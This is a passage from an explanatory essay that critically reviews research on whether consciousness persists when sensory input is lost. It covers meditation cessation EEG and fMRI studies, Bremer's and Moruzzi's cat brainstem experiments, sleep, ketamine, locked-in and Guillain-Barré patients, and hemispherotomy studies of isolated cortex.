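*Investigation of advanced mindfulness meditation "cessation" experiences* (Chowdhury, van Lutterveld et al., 2023) found that alpha waves weakened steadily before a cessation and recovered afterwards, while theta waves strengthened slightly beforehand. *Neurophenomenological Investigation of Mindfulness Meditation "Cessation" Experiences Using EEG Network Analysis* (van Lutterveld, Chowdhury et al., 2024) measured how consistently the alpha waves at different electrodes kept time with one another. This coordination declined between about 21 and 3 seconds before a cessation and increased again over the 40 seconds after it. The two findings may not be separate, because when alpha is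 weak, noise makes up more of the signal and the timing between electrodes is harder to detect.

The latest paper on these recordings, van Lutterveld, Cahaly and colleagues (2026), *Brain criticality and advanced meditation "cessation" events*, is about criticality, the balance between order and chaos that also came up in the jhana research. They used detrended fluctuation analysis, which measures how strongly a signal's past carries over into its future. It works in four steps:

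1. Add up the signal as it goes along, to get a running total.
2. Cut the running total into windows of n samples and remove the smooth trend from each.
3. Calculate the typical size of the fluctuations that remain, F(n).
4. Repeat with windows of other lengths and find the exponent α for which F(n) ∝ n^α.

For random noise, α is 0.5, so doubling the window length makes the fluctuations about 1.4 times as large, whereas an α of 1 means they double. Van Lutterveld and colleagues treat an α near 1 as a sign that the brain is close to the critical point.

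The exponent, averaged over all electrodes, began to rise sharply about 11 seconds before a cessation. The main analysis left out the three seconds on either side of the cessation because of the blink. When the researchers filtered the blink out of 29 cessations, the exponent averaged 0.86 just before the cessation, 0.81 around its start and 0.96 one to three seconds later. It then stayed above the control level until about 24 seconds after the cessation.

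By then Ingram had been conscious again for some time, so a raised exponent alone doesn't show that experience has stopped. It also doesn't distinguish losing consciousness from having a richer experience. Van Lutterveld and colleagues cite research in which both anaesthesia and psychedelics moved the brain closer to the critical point.

The rise may even just reflect the fall in alpha. If a signal's power follows P(f) ∝ f^k, as in the spectral exponent measure described earlier, then α = (1 − k)/2, so a steeper spectrum raises α. A strong alpha rhythm tends to lower α, because a repeating wave does not build up large fluctuations over longer windows. Alpha is normally strongest at the back of the head, where Ingram's baseline exponents were lowest (0.5 to 0.6, compared with 0.8 to 0.9 at the front), though his alpha may not follow the usual pattern. Van Lutterveld and colleagues consider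 the two effects largely independent because they follow different time courses. They could check by removing the alpha rhythm and rerunning the analysis.

A cessation could also be a brief lapse into sleep. Alpha waves give way to theta waves as people fall asleep, and before a cessation Ingram may see rotating objects or moving landscapes, much as people do in the hypnagogic state. His sense of clarity afterwards suggests something other than falling asleep, but it is evidence only about what followed the gap. To test this, sleep specialists could score the recordings without knowing where the cessations were.

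The researchers acknowledge that Ingram leads a charity whose fundraising might benefit from the paper, and that the charity has funded another author's research programme. Ingram has also put recordings online that include similar events, so that other scientists can examine them.

### Extended cessation in the scanner

Some advanced meditators say they can deliberately stop experience for minutes, hours or longer. Theravada texts call this *nirodha samāpatti*, the cessation of perception and feeling, and some rank it as the highest attainment in meditation. Researchers use the more neutral term "extended cessation".

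The first brain study of extended cessation appeared in November 2026. In *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation*, Yang, Kadambi and colleagues (2026) scanned three men aged 32, 46 and 66, who estimated that they had meditated for 9,000 to 35,000 hours. Each man completed three consecutive 15-minute runs. Before each run, he set an intention to stay in cessation for about 15 minutes. He pressed a button as he began to enter the state and again when he came out, and the researchers discarded the first and last minute of data between the two presses.

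For comparison, the men did the same control tasks as in the jhana scans, recalling the past week or counting down, for eight minutes at a time. The researchers did not use ordinary rest because experienced meditators may slip into meditation when they have nothing to do. The two tasks gave similar results, so the researchers combined them.

As in the jhana scans, they measured local synchrony, also called regional homogeneity, and not activation. A crowd clapping softly in time would score higher than a crowd clapping loudly at random. During extended cessation, compared with the control tasks:

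- Synchrony was higher in the left visual cortex and other areas towards the back of the brain, in part of the right prefrontal cortex, and in brainstem nuclei that help to regulate the heart and breathing.
- Synchrony was lower in the left insula, the lower parts of the prefrontal cortex, the right cortex for touch and movement, and the hippocampus. It was also lower in brainstem nuclei involved in orienting, movement and motivation.

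Yang and colleagues suggest that experience can stop without the whole brain shutting down. In their account, the sensory areas keep working but lose contact with the regions that integrate perception with feeling, memory and goals. Measures of local synchrony can't test this, but a separate analysis of connections across the cortex gives it some support. In that analysis, connections weakened in the integrating regions and strengthened in the sensory and motor areas.

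Some of the changes in the integrating regions and deep brain structures went in the opposite direction in the oldest of the three men, who used a different method to enter cessation. The cessation runs also came after all the other scans, when the men may have been tired. Yang and colleagues present extended cessation as wakefulness without consciousness, but they recorded no EEG and did not test whether the men were awake. Each man's button press shows only that he was awake by the end of the run.

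Their interpretation of the visual cortex is also puzzling. The overall pattern most resembled maps of attention and visual perception from earlier brain-imaging research, and least resembled those of fear, stress and pain. They connect this with the clarity and peace that people report after extended cessation, but they scanned the men during cessation, when by their own account the men were perceiving nothing.

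### Could lost memory explain cessation?

Nobody can report a lack of experience while it is happening. Yang and colleagues inferred it from a questionnaire that the men filled in later, two of them after data collection had ended. The questionnaire asked how they typically practise and experience extended cessation, so the answers are weak evidence about any particular 15 minutes in the scanner.

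Even a meditator who reports immediately after a cessation that nothing was there may have had experiences and formed no memory of them. A patient under light sedation, for example, may talk to the doctor throughout a procedure and remember none of it the next day. Someone in very deep pure awareness might also have so little to recall afterward that it seemed as if nothing had been there. If so, some cessations would be pure awareness that people forgot.

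The scans don't rule this out. The hippocampus helps to form memories, so its lower synchrony would be equally unsurprising whether the men had stopped storing what they experienced or had no experience to store. Yang and colleagues also suggest that "experience during EC becomes less embedded" in memory, which is hard to reconcile with their view that there was no experience.

The men came out after roughly the time they had intended, which raises a similar question. The researchers say that the intention set beforehand needs no conscious monitoring, but they accept that they can't explain how it works. Some process in the brain must have kept approximate time, but we can't tell from the men's later reports whether they were aware of it as it happened.

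Researchers could interrupt a cessation at an unpredictable moment and immediately ask the meditator what had just been happening. This would help a little, because the meditator would have less time to forget, but it would not help if the brain had never stored the experience.

A measure that doesn't depend on memory would be more informative. Researchers could apply magnetic pulses during an extended cessation and calculate the perturbational complexity index. If someone who later reported nothing had a score in the waking range, that would suggest that experience had continued without leaving a memory. A score as low as in deep sleep or under propofol would support the meditators' account, if the EEG showed they had not fallen asleep.

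## Do animals and patients stay conscious when almost all sensory input is lost?

Floaters and meditators still have working senses, so stronger evidence comes from animals with severed nerve pathways and patients whose nerves have failed. These cases suggest that animals can stay awake, and people conscious, with very little sensory input. But almost all of these animals and patients kept some input, and the strength of the evidence from each case depends on what remained.

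### An old theory of sleep

Lilly built his tank to test the old idea that the brain stays awake only because the senses keep stimulating it. According to the 2015 review *Neurons containing orexin or melanin concentrating hormone reciprocally regulate wake and sleep*, people in the early twentieth century still believed that they fell asleep simply because they closed their eyes.

The best-known evidence came from a patient whom the German physician Adolf Strümpell described in the 1870s. As Lyman recounts in *Insomnia; and Other Disorders of Sleep* (1885), disease had left the young man without feeling, and he could sense the outside world only through his right eye and left ear. Whenever someone bandaged both, he fell asleep within two or three minutes.

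Lyman, a Chicago physician, thought that a sensory signal must last long enough to reach consciousness, about a seventh of a second for a sound. He believed that in a tired brain, the signals become too weak or too infrequent to keep a person conscious. He compared this to gas bubbling up through water, where the surface goes almost still if the bubbles become small enough.

Strümpell's case is weak evidence for this theory. With his eye and ear covered and no feeling in his skin, the young man could not have noticed a question or a touch, so he would have failed to respond whether he was asleep or awake. Nobody could yet record human brain waves to check. Later doctors also regarded him as hysterical and suspected that suggestion had sent him to sleep. Covering his last working eye was a strong hint about what should happen next, like the panic button in Orne's experiment. It is also unclear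 how much he still felt from inside his body, such as his heartbeat and breathing.

Lyman's own book contains evidence that stimulation is not enough to keep people awake. A US Navy officer told him of exhausted men who fell asleep despite the noise of a long bombardment.

Better evidence came from encephalitis lethargica, a brain inflammation that became epidemic around the time of the First World War. Some patients slept for weeks or months, although doctors could usually rouse them and found no loss of sensation that would explain the sleep. The Viennese neurologist Constantin von Economo examined the brains of patients who had died and concluded that the front of the hypothalamus produces sleep and the back produces waking. Walle Nauta later damaged the same regions in rats and reached the same conclusion from their behaviour.

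### Bremer's two cuts

In the 1930s the Belgian physiologist Frédéric Bremer used EEG to study this question in cats. The brainstem connects the spinal cord to the rest of the brain and consists, from bottom to top, of the medulla, pons and midbrain. Bremer cut between the medulla and the spinal cord in some cats, and through the midbrain in others (Grady, Boes and Geerling, 2022, *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness*).

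In cats with the lower cut, the EEG still alternated normally between sleeping and waking patterns. Cats with the upper cut had large, synchronised waves like those of sleep. Bremer attributed the difference to the cranial nerves, which carry signals from the head and some internal organs directly to the brain. The upper cut separated most of these nerves from the forebrain (the cortex, thalamus, hypothalamus and nearby structures), while the lower cut left them connected.

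The table compares Bremer's two cuts with one that researchers tried in the 1950s.

| Place of the cut | Senses still connected to the forebrain | EEG in the first days |
|---|---|---|
| Below the medulla | Sight, smell, hearing, taste, balance, touch on the face, and some signals from internal organs | Alternates between sleep and waking |
| Middle of the pons | Sight and smell | Mostly waking |
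| Midbrain | Sight and smell | Sleep-like |

According to Jouvet's *Neurophysiology of the States of Sleep* (1967), Bremer's result mattered so much because it seemed to show that signals from the senses cause wakefulness. Supporters of the "passive" theory of sleep, such as Nathaniel Kleitman, held that only wakefulness needs an explanation, because sleep is simply what happens when wakefulness stops.

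However, the cats with the upper cut could still receive signals from the eyes and nose, and their EEG still looked like that of a sleeping cat. Bremer's experiment could not show whether two senses were too few to keep them awake or the cut had severed something other than sensory nerves.

### Arousal without the sensory pathways

Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun provided evidence for the second explanation in 1949. In cats, they found a zone from the medulla to the thalamus where electrical stimulation changed the EEG from a sleep-like pattern to a waking one. Much of this zone lay in the reticular formation, a network of cells in the core of the brainstem.

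Sensory fibres also run through the brainstem, so the current might have woken the brain by setting off sensations. To check this, Moruzzi and Magoun destroyed different parts of the midbrain. Stimulation still woke the brain after they damaged the sides and underside, but not after they damaged the core. They concluded that they had been stimulating a separate route, which became known as the ascending reticular activating system. *Horace Winchell Magoun* (Marshall, 2024) describes it as an arousal system between the incoming sensory channels and the outgoing signals to muscles, glands and internal organs.

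Donald Lindsley and colleagues tested the same idea with lesions instead of stimulation. Destroying the core of the midbrain gave cats a coma-like EEG even when the main sensory pathways around it were intact, but destroying the outer parts, where those pathways run, did not. So in these animals, sensory signals were not enough for a waking EEG without the arousal system, and the arousal system could produce one even after much of the sensory input was lost.

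The way arousal spreads also suggests that a general system produces it. A sound or touch that wakes an animal changes the EEG across the whole cortex, not just in the area for that sense. It can do so even after surgeons have removed that area.

These experiments were crude by later standards. Grady and colleagues point out that Moruzzi and Magoun stimulated large parts of the brainstem at 50 to 300 pulses per second, much faster than most brainstem cells fire. Stimulating many other parts of the brain, and even nerves in the body, can also wake an animal. Such experiments show that a region can cause arousal, but not that the brain needs it to stay awake.

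The arousal system also depends partly on the senses. According to Jouvet, the sensory pathways send side branches into it, which is presumably how an alarm clock wakes a sleeper. But its cells also fire spontaneously, and chemicals in the blood such as adrenaline help keep it active. It can use input from many senses and does not need any particular one.

Supporters of the passive theory adapted it to the new findings by proposing that the arousal system gradually tires, and that a drop in sensory input then makes its activity fall rapidly. Jouvet objected that stimulation can sometimes cause sleep, and that caged cats sleep for about 60 percent of the day, which is hard to explain by fatigue.

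### Fewer senses and more waking

In the 1950s researchers looked for the exact level at which a cut stops the brain from waking. Cats became comatose if the cut was just in front of the roots of the trigeminal nerve, which carries touch from the face, but not if it was just behind them. One explanation was that the brain needs signals from the face to stay awake.

To test whether the coma came from losing feeling in the face, a team that included Moruzzi changed the angle of the cut. The new cut still separated the trigeminal nerve from the forebrain but left more of the upper pons attached, and the cats did not become comatose. A second cut slightly further forward did cause coma. The researchers concluded that waking depended on a small amount of tissue in the upper pons, not on feeling in the face.

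These "midpontine" cats were awake for longer than usual. Jouvet reports that they had fast, waking-type EEG 78 percent of the time, instead of 37 percent. They followed moving objects with their eyes, though only up and down, because the cut had disconnected the nerves for sideways movement. Their pupils widened in darkness and sometimes at the sight of a mouse, and their eyes could focus on near objects. This alertness lasted for days, so irritation from the surgery is unlikely to explain it.

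Midpontine cats were mostly awake, while Bremer's cats with midbrain cuts had a sleep-like EEG. The extra upper pons tissue connected to the forebrain in midpontine cats can explain this difference. The number of connected senses can't, because the forebrain received signals from sight and smell in both groups. This comparison is the best evidence from these experiments that the arousal system matters more than the amount of sensory input.

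The cut that removed the midpontine cats' other senses also disconnected parts of the lower brainstem that seem to promote sleep, so we can't conclude that losing those senses made the cats more alert. In one experiment that Jouvet describes, researchers injected the anaesthetic thiopentone into the blood supply of different parts of a cat's brain. The EEG slowed down as expected when the drug reached the forebrain, but sped up when they confined it to the lower brainstem, presumably because it had silenced cells that normally suppress arousal. Cooling part of the medulla also woke cats up.

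Later work has supported the importance of the upper brainstem. Grady and colleagues describe a comparison of patients whose brainstem damage caused a coma with patients whose damage did not. Damage to a small part of the upper pons was much more common in the coma group. According to Grady and colleagues, this region of the upper brainstem is the only place in the nervous system where a single small injury can cause coma. Researchers still don't know which of its cells are essential. Removing individual chemical messengers, or the cells that make them, has not abolished wakefulness.

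### Waking EEG returns

For several days after Bremer's upper cut, the forebrain seems unable to wake. But in cats that survived more than eight days, periods of fast EEG appeared and gradually became more common. Grady and colleagues report that some animals also regained a daily rhythm over about a month. Some people who survive a stroke in the same region recover from coma in a similar way.

In a few of Jouvet's examples, the cats' eyes also followed moving objects while the EEG was fast, which suggests waking. REM sleep produces a fast EEG too, but the fast periods did not coincide with the bodily signs of REM sleep that the disconnected brainstem still produced.

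The forebrain must therefore have its own means of arousal. Jouvet suggests the hypothalamus but calls the evidence indefinite. The delay may occur because the forebrain first has to recover from the shock of losing its connections, or because its cells slowly become more sensitive to the signals they still receive. The second explanation resembles the gain account of hallucinations, in which cells deprived of input become more excitable over hours or days.

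*Sleep-waking states develop independently in the isolated forebrain and brain stem* (Villablanca, 2001) reports the same independence in kittens whose midbrains were cut through when they were between 9 and 27 days old. The forebrain and brain stem each went on to develop their own states of sleep and waking.

These forebrains still received input through sight and smell, and from hormones and other chemical signals in the blood. The experiments show that a forebrain can recover signs of waking without the lower brainstem or most of the senses, but they don't show that it could do so with no senses at all.

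### Was anyone conscious behind the waking EEG?

A fast EEG and moving eyes are signs of arousal, but a cat can't report whether it experiences anything. A cat's EEG and behavior also don't always match. Jouvet cites cats with midbrain damage that behaved as if awake, although a painful stimulus no longer made their EEG fast. Other cats, with damage to the back of the hypothalamus, seemed comatose, but their EEG could still change to a waking pattern.

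The French neurologist François Lhermitte and colleagues described a patient in whom disease had destroyed the reticular formation of the midbrain. The patient's eyelids drooped, and the lack of speech and movement looked like coma. Yet the patient could answer very complicated questions accurately by slightly bending a forearm, so hearing must have been intact. Without that small movement, doctors would probably have concluded that the patient was unconscious. Researchers may have made the same mistake with some of the cats.

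Lhermitte's patient seems to contradict the claim that the upper brainstem is essential for waking, but the critical tissue extends into the upper pons, which may have survived. A single old case also can't establish that the damage was as complete as the description implies.

Experiments on the thalamus are also relevant, because signals from every sense except smell normally pass through it to reach the cortex. In one experiment, surgeons removed the whole thalamus from cats, except for the relays for sight. The cats were awake and moving within one to three days, though their normal waking EEG took ten days to return. Rats with almost the entire thalamus destroyed spent normal amounts of time asleep and awake.

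The brainstem must therefore have another way to wake the cortex. One candidate is the basal forebrain, a group of structures in front of the hypothalamus. In lightly anaesthetised rats, researchers woke the cortex by stimulating the brainstem, then numbed the basal forebrain with lidocaine. The EEG returned to a sleep-like pattern. Numbing the thalamus did not prevent lasting arousal.

Grady and colleagues conclude that wakefulness doesn't require the thalamus, but connections between the thalamus and the cortex matter for the contents of consciousness. A rat without a thalamus may be awake but experience very little of its surroundings. To find out what experience is like when sensory input falls, researchers need people who can describe it afterwards.

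### Dreams and the sleeping senses

People regularly have experiences in dreams while the brain blocks most sensory input. Bayne and colleagues explain that the same changes in brain chemistry that keep sensory signals from affecting the cortex also inhibit the nerve cells that control the muscles. A dreamer can therefore experience running from a fire without feeling the bed or moving their legs.

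The senses keep working during sleep, and some of their signals reach the brain. Lyman describes three people whose brains the Italian physiologist Angelo Mosso could observe directly through holes in their skulls. If a light fell on their closed eyelids while they slept, or something mildly stimulated another sense, their breathing and heartbeat sped up and more blood flowed to the brain, even when they did not wake.

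In another experiment, a German physiologist struck a gong at intervals through the night and measured how loud it had to be to wake the sleeper. Sleep was deepest about an hour after it began. A loud enough sound always woke the sleeper, so sleep blocks sensory input only to a degree. Lyman also thought that the cold towards morning could cause dreams, which suggests that a dreamer is sometimes less disconnected than they seem.

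Dreams are good evidence that experience can continue with little current sensory input. They don't show that a brain that had never received sensory input could have experiences, because dreamers can draw on a lifetime of memories. People who go blind, for example, can still have visual dreams and imagine what things look like.

### Non-REM sleep

When researchers wake people from non-REM sleep, which involves little dreaming, and ask what was going through their minds, some describe a dream or a thought. Others feel that they were experiencing something but can't say what, as in the white dreams described earlier. The rest report nothing.

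The brain restricts sensory input in all three cases, so reduced input alone can't determine whether people experience anything. The state of the brain seems to matter more. In their study of cortex disconnected by hemispherotomy, Colombo and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers woke people repeatedly during the night. The balance between slow and fast EEG activity just before waking partly predicted whether the person would report a dream. Other researchers have linked particular patterns of slow waves to reports of no experience.

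This helps explain why silence and darkness have such varied effects. A floater who stays alert receives almost the same input as one who falls into dreamless sleep. But as with cessations, people who report experiencing nothing may simply have forgotten what they experienced.

### Ketamine

The anaesthetic ketamine can disconnect people from sensory input more thoroughly than sleep does. At some doses, according to Bayne and colleagues, it blocks signals from inside the body as well as from outside, so patients can have surgery without responding. Many still have vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. In the comparison of anaesthetics described earlier, all six people who received ketamine reported dreams, and their perturbational complexity scores were close to waking levels.

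The complexity scores were measured while the drug was acting, whereas a report given afterwards could describe something that happened as the person was waking up. The scores therefore make it more likely that the experiences occurred while the person was unresponsive.

Ketamine provides the strongest evidence so far that experience can continue without the usual signals from the heart, lungs and other organs, which floatation tanks leave in place. The drug stops these signals from having their usual effect but leaves the nerves intact, and some signals may still influence the brain without the patient noticing. Ketamine also changes the brain's own activity, so it can't show what someone would experience if they lost only their sensory input.

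### Locked-in syndrome

In sleep and under ketamine, the brain's connections stay intact and work normally again within minutes or hours, but injury and disease can damage them. Bayne and colleagues discuss three such conditions, which differ in what patients can still do and sense.

| Condition | Movement that remains | Sensory input that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Locked-in syndrome | Blinking and vertical eye movements, or none | Largely intact |
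| Severe Guillain-Barré syndrome | None at the worst stage | Greatly reduced; some patients can still hear |
| The patient reported by Rohaut and colleagues | None | No sight, hearing or touch; smell and signals from internal organs are not among the listed losses |

Locked-in syndrome usually follows damage to the front of the pons, which severs almost all the fibres that control movement. Patients are plainly conscious and can often communicate by looking up or blinking, because the nerve that raises the eyes and eyelids survives. Injury only a short distance further back causes coma, which is another sign that wakefulness depends on particular tissue in the brainstem.

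Some locked-in patients lose even the nerve function they need to blink, and can no longer respond in any way. Bayne and colleagues see every reason to think these patients remain conscious, since losing the ability to blink is unlikely to end experience. The syndrome shows that consciousness doesn't need movement, but it is little help in deciding whether consciousness needs sensation, because locked-in patients can still see, hear and usually feel.

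The opposite cases, in which people lose sensation but can still move and speak, would be ideal. Many people lose one sense, and some of them still have the corresponding kind of experience. For example, some people who go deaf hear music that isn't playing. Surgeons can also make patients see, hear or feel things, including sensations inside the body, by stimulating the cortex without any signal from the sense organs.

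Late-stage multiple sclerosis and some diseases of the mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, can severely damage several senses. But Bayne and colleagues know of nobody who has lost every sensory pathway and can still move. Such patients would be best able to describe life without sensation.

### Severe Guillain-Barré syndrome

Guillain-Barré syndrome is an inflammation of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. In its most severe form, paralysis spreads to the whole body, including the eyes and face, and many sensory nerves stop carrying signals. The patient may lose even the reflexes that doctors use to test for brain death, although brain scans show no damage.

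In the early stages, patients are clearly conscious and can communicate with whatever movement they have left. Many report vivid dreams and intense hallucinations. Bayne and colleagues compare some of these to the hallucinations of astronauts in weightlessness and of people in sensory deprivation tanks. All three groups receive less information from the skin and muscles about the position of the body, which could be a common cause.

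But unlike floaters, the patients are also seriously ill and often frightened, and they may be on a ventilator, short of sleep and taking strong drugs. Their sleep-wake cycle breaks down as the illness continues, so some hallucinations could be dreams that intrude into waking. The hallucinations are evidence about the illness, but nobody can say how much reduced sensation contributes to them.

Once patients are completely paralysed, doctors have to rely on brain recordings to judge whether they are conscious. The limited EEG evidence shows either a normal waking pattern or mild slowing. An EEG dominated by slow waves would have suggested that losing input had shut down the cortex. In some patients, researchers have also found EEG responses to sounds, and changes in the brain's oxygen use after asking the patient to perform a mental task. Following an instruction requires hearing and understanding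 it, so it is much stronger evidence of consciousness than a normal EEG.

When a patient passes a test of consciousness that relies on hearing, the result is also evidence that the patient can still hear. The patients who most convincingly prove that they are conscious therefore have an important sense intact. If their illness had blocked hearing as well, they would have failed the same test, whether or not they were conscious.

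Later in the illness, the EEG becomes harder to interpret. Patients who recover tend to be confused at first and to remember little, but some recall being vividly conscious, though in an altered state, while completely paralysed. Like the recordings, these memories suggest that experience continued. Patients may misdate them, however, because without a normal day and night they could easily confuse the days of total paralysis with those just before or after.

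The gaps in other patients' memories are only weak evidence that consciousness requires sensory input, because severe illness and sedation both disrupt memory.

Some input probably reached even the most severely affected patients, whose sensory block Bayne and colleagues describe as severe but incomplete. The disease usually spares the central nervous system, which includes the optic nerve, so light may register if someone lifts the patient's eyelids. The blood also still carries chemical signals to the brain.

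### A patient without sight, hearing, touch or movement

In 2017, Benjamin Rohaut and colleagues described the closest known case to a conscious person without senses. A combination of conditions had left the patient unable to see, hear, feel touch or move. Bayne and colleagues cite it as a case of complete sensory and motor disconnection in a conscious patient.

At the bedside, Rohaut's patient would look as unresponsive as a fully locked-in patient, because neither can move. But a doctor can explain to the locked-in patient what has happened, and a relative can talk to them and hold their hand. Rohaut's patient could receive none of this, so if both were conscious, their experiences would have been very different.

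Losing sensory input also makes ordinary tests for hidden consciousness unreliable. In one common test, researchers ask an unresponsive patient to imagine something and look for a change in brain activity. About 15 percent of patients in a vegetative state, who show no outward sign of awareness, can follow such instructions. Bayne and colleagues suspect that more of these patients are conscious, because someone who can't hear the instructions will fail the test even if they are fully conscious. They think intensive care units are probably already treating people who are conscious but cut off from the outside world.

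Measures of complexity avoid the problem because they don't depend on the patient's senses. Bayne and colleagues report that such measures detected a capacity for consciousness in Rohaut's patient. This evidence is indirect and comes from one person with several medical problems. "Complete" disconnection refers only to sight, hearing and touch, so it doesn't rule out smell or signals from the heart, lungs and gut. The measures can suggest that the patient was conscious, but they can't show whether the patient experienced thoughts, dreams, a heartbeat or something else.

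## Is there consciousness in brain tissue cut off from the body?

Rohaut's patient could not see, hear, feel touch or move, but may still have smelled things or felt a heartbeat. Some living brain tissue is even more isolated. To treat epilepsy, surgeons sometimes disconnect half of a child's brain and leave it alive in the skull, and researchers have kept whole animal brains alive outside the body. The EEG of the isolated human tissue is full of slow waves, which makes consciousness there unlikely, but no existing test can settle the question.

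Bayne and colleagues use the term "island of awareness" for a possible conscious system whose experiences would not depend on current input from the world or the body, and which could not express them through movement. This definition excludes unresponsive patients who can hear instructions, and dreamers, who will wake up and may describe the dream. Bayne and colleagues proposed looking for islands in three places: a surgically disconnected hemisphere, a whole brain outside the body, and an organoid, which is a small piece of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells.

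### What hemispherotomy cuts

Some children have dozens of seizures a day that start in one damaged hemisphere and don't respond to drugs. Surgeons can remove the hemisphere (hemispherectomy) or disconnect it and leave it in place (hemispherotomy). They now usually prefer hemispherotomy because it causes fewer complications.

In a hemispherotomy, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. They also cut the fibres that connect the damaged hemisphere to the thalamus and brainstem, and through them to the body. They may remove some tissue, such as the temporal lobe, but they leave the blood supply to the rest intact. Seizures can then no longer spread to the healthy side.

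This goes much further than split-brain surgery, in which surgeons cut only the connections between the hemispheres. Afterwards, each hemisphere still receives signals from the senses and the brainstem and can still control muscles.

People who have had a whole hemisphere removed are clearly conscious, so half a cortex is enough for consciousness if it stays connected to the rest of the brain and body. Studying an isolated hemisphere could show whether those connections are necessary.

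The isolation isn't always complete. In some patients, the isolated cortex still receives smell signals. Bayne and colleagues also mention possible remaining connections through the hypothalamus and the place where the optic nerves cross. Because both hemispheres share a blood supply, hormones and drugs reach the isolated side too.

### Slow waves in awake children

Colombo and colleagues searched the records of an epilepsy surgery centre in Milan for children with good EEG recordings from before and after this kind of surgery, and found ten. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven and the rear part of a hemisphere in the other three. The children were 2 to 11 years old at the first recording, and the second took place 7 to 35 months after the operation. The children lay awake on a bed or in a parent's arms, and some of the younger ones watched cartoons. A neurologist excluded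 every stretch with epileptic discharges, which left an average of about seven minutes per recording.

The table shows how many children changed in each direction after surgery, with the p-value for the average change.

| Change after surgery | Isolated side | Connected side |
|---|---|---|
| More slow-wave power | 10 of 10 (p = 0.011) | 9 of 10 (p = 0.18) |
| Steeper spectrum (more negative exponent) | 10 of 10 (p = 0.0001) | 5 of 10 (p = 0.11) |

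To interpret the spectral exponents, the researchers compared them with recordings of 44 healthy children who were awake or napping. The connected side was closest to the waking range both before and after surgery. The isolated side was close to the lightest stage of sleep before surgery and between the two deepest stages of non-REM sleep afterward.

The connected side may also have been affected. Colombo and colleagues report no significant increase in slow waves there, but nine of the ten children had more than before. If increases and decreases were equally likely, at least nine of ten children would change in the same direction only about 2 percent of the time. Most of the children had a smaller increase there than on the isolated side, and the spectral exponent did not change consistently, so the main result still stands.

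Activity on the isolated side also differed from ordinary deep sleep. The slow waves were smaller and lasted longer, and there were no sleep spindles, the short bursts of faster waves that the thalamus generates during non-REM sleep. Anil Seth, one of the researchers, warns in Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* that "you can't really say it's 'sleep'", because in a connected brain the thalamus and other deep structures coordinate sleep.

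### Why the isolated side slows down

The operation cut the two hemispheres off from each other, but only the isolated hemisphere also lost its input from the thalamus and brainstem, and only its activity slowed markedly. Colombo and colleagues therefore attribute the slow waves mainly to the loss of input from structures below the cortex.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because only the damaged hemisphere lost connections with a healthy one. But recordings from people who had only their corpus callosum cut also suggest that cortex doesn't slow down just because it has lost contact with the other hemisphere.

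Animal experiments support the same conclusion. Researchers can undercut a small block of cortex, called a slab, so that it keeps its blood supply but receives no signals from the rest of the brain. Bayne and colleagues describe an experiment by Timofeev and others that compared slabs of different sizes. Slabs of 10 by 6 millimetres produced bursts of activity about once every 10 to 30 seconds. Slabs of 30 by 20 millimetres, about the size of one fold of cortex, produced them about once a second, much like the slow waves of deep sleep. A larger slab contains more cells that can excite one another, so a new burst starts sooner.

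Slices of cortex in a dish also produce slow waves. Colombo and colleagues regard these waves as the default activity of cortex that receives no outside drive, and their recordings show that the pattern can last for years in a human brain.

Hemispherotomy cuts off subcortical input, which includes signals from the eyes, ears and skin as well as the chemical signals that keep the cortex aroused. These results therefore don't show that a brain would fall into deep sleep if it lost only its senses. The midpontine cats described earlier had lost most of their senses but kept part of the upper brainstem, and their EEG was mostly that of a waking animal. This makes it more likely that the slow waves in the isolated hemisphere come from the loss of arousal than from the loss of sensation.

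### Do slow waves rule out consciousness?

Slow waves suggest that consciousness is absent but do not prove it. They can dominate the EEG of people with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, who are plainly conscious. They also occur in some psychedelic states. Even in the deepest stage of sleep, people report some experience after about 30 percent of awakenings, according to a large survey that Colombo and colleagues cite.

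The type of slow wave may be more informative. Large, steep, widespread slow waves probably reflect arousing signals from the brainstem and thalamus, and people woken after them are more likely to report dreams. Small, shallow, local ones tend to precede reports of no experience. The waves in the isolated cortex look more like the small kind, as we would expect in tissue that the brainstem can't reach. But the researchers had only 19 electrodes on each child's head, too few to trace where each wave started and how it spread.

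Scalp electrodes also blend activity from a wide area, so slow waves could hide a small region that behaves as if awake. Electrodes inside the brain have detected such regions during sleepwalking and similar episodes. In another patient, however, such electrodes showed that part of an isolated frontal lobe was even less active than in deep sleep. Its activity alternated between bursts and silence, a pattern typical of very deep anaesthesia and coma.

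The cortex that surgeons disconnect is also already damaged. Four of the ten children had malformed cortex, and six had lost blood flow or oxygen around birth. This damage probably explains why the spectrum was slightly abnormal before surgery. It can't explain why the spectrum became steeper in every child after surgery, but the operation may have injured some tissue as well as disconnecting it.

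In the preprint, *Hemispherotomy*, Colombo and colleagues described their findings as "challenging the possibility" of islands of awareness after this surgery. In the published paper, they wrote more cautiously that the findings "provisionally support" absent or reduced awareness. The later wording is better, particularly since nobody recorded the children asleep. If the isolated side has its own cycle of more and less active periods, a few minutes of recording on one day could easily miss it.

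### Preserved networks in brain scans

The isolated hemisphere looks much more normal on brain scans than on EEG. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues scanned two boys, aged 4 and 17, about three years after surgery (*Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, 2020). Both were doing well, and the older one attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages.

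As expected, activity in the two hemispheres was almost uncorrelated, at 0.09 in the older boy and 0.03 in the younger, compared with typical values of 0.50 and 0.75 in healthy children of similar ages. Blood flow in the isolated hemisphere was about 37 percent of the healthy level in the older boy and 76 percent in the younger. Yet activity in different regions of that hemisphere still rose and fell together in the usual networks, including the default-mode network and those for vision, hearing and movement.

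Some of this coordination could come from blood vessels instead of nerve cells, because this kind of scan measures changes in blood oxygen. In the younger boy, activity in the isolated hemisphere at first seemed to follow activity in the cerebellum, although the surgeons had cut the connections between them. The link disappeared when the researchers removed the signal from a large vein. The networks within the hemisphere remained after the same correction, but smaller vessels could still have affected the results.

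The phrase "lower level of consciousness" in the paper's title is based on results from only the older boy. Blauwblomme and colleagues had trained a computer program to distinguish minimally conscious patients from patients in a vegetative state, and they applied it to each of his hemispheres. It calculated a 96 percent probability that the connected hemisphere belonged with the minimally conscious patients, compared with 65 percent for the isolated one.

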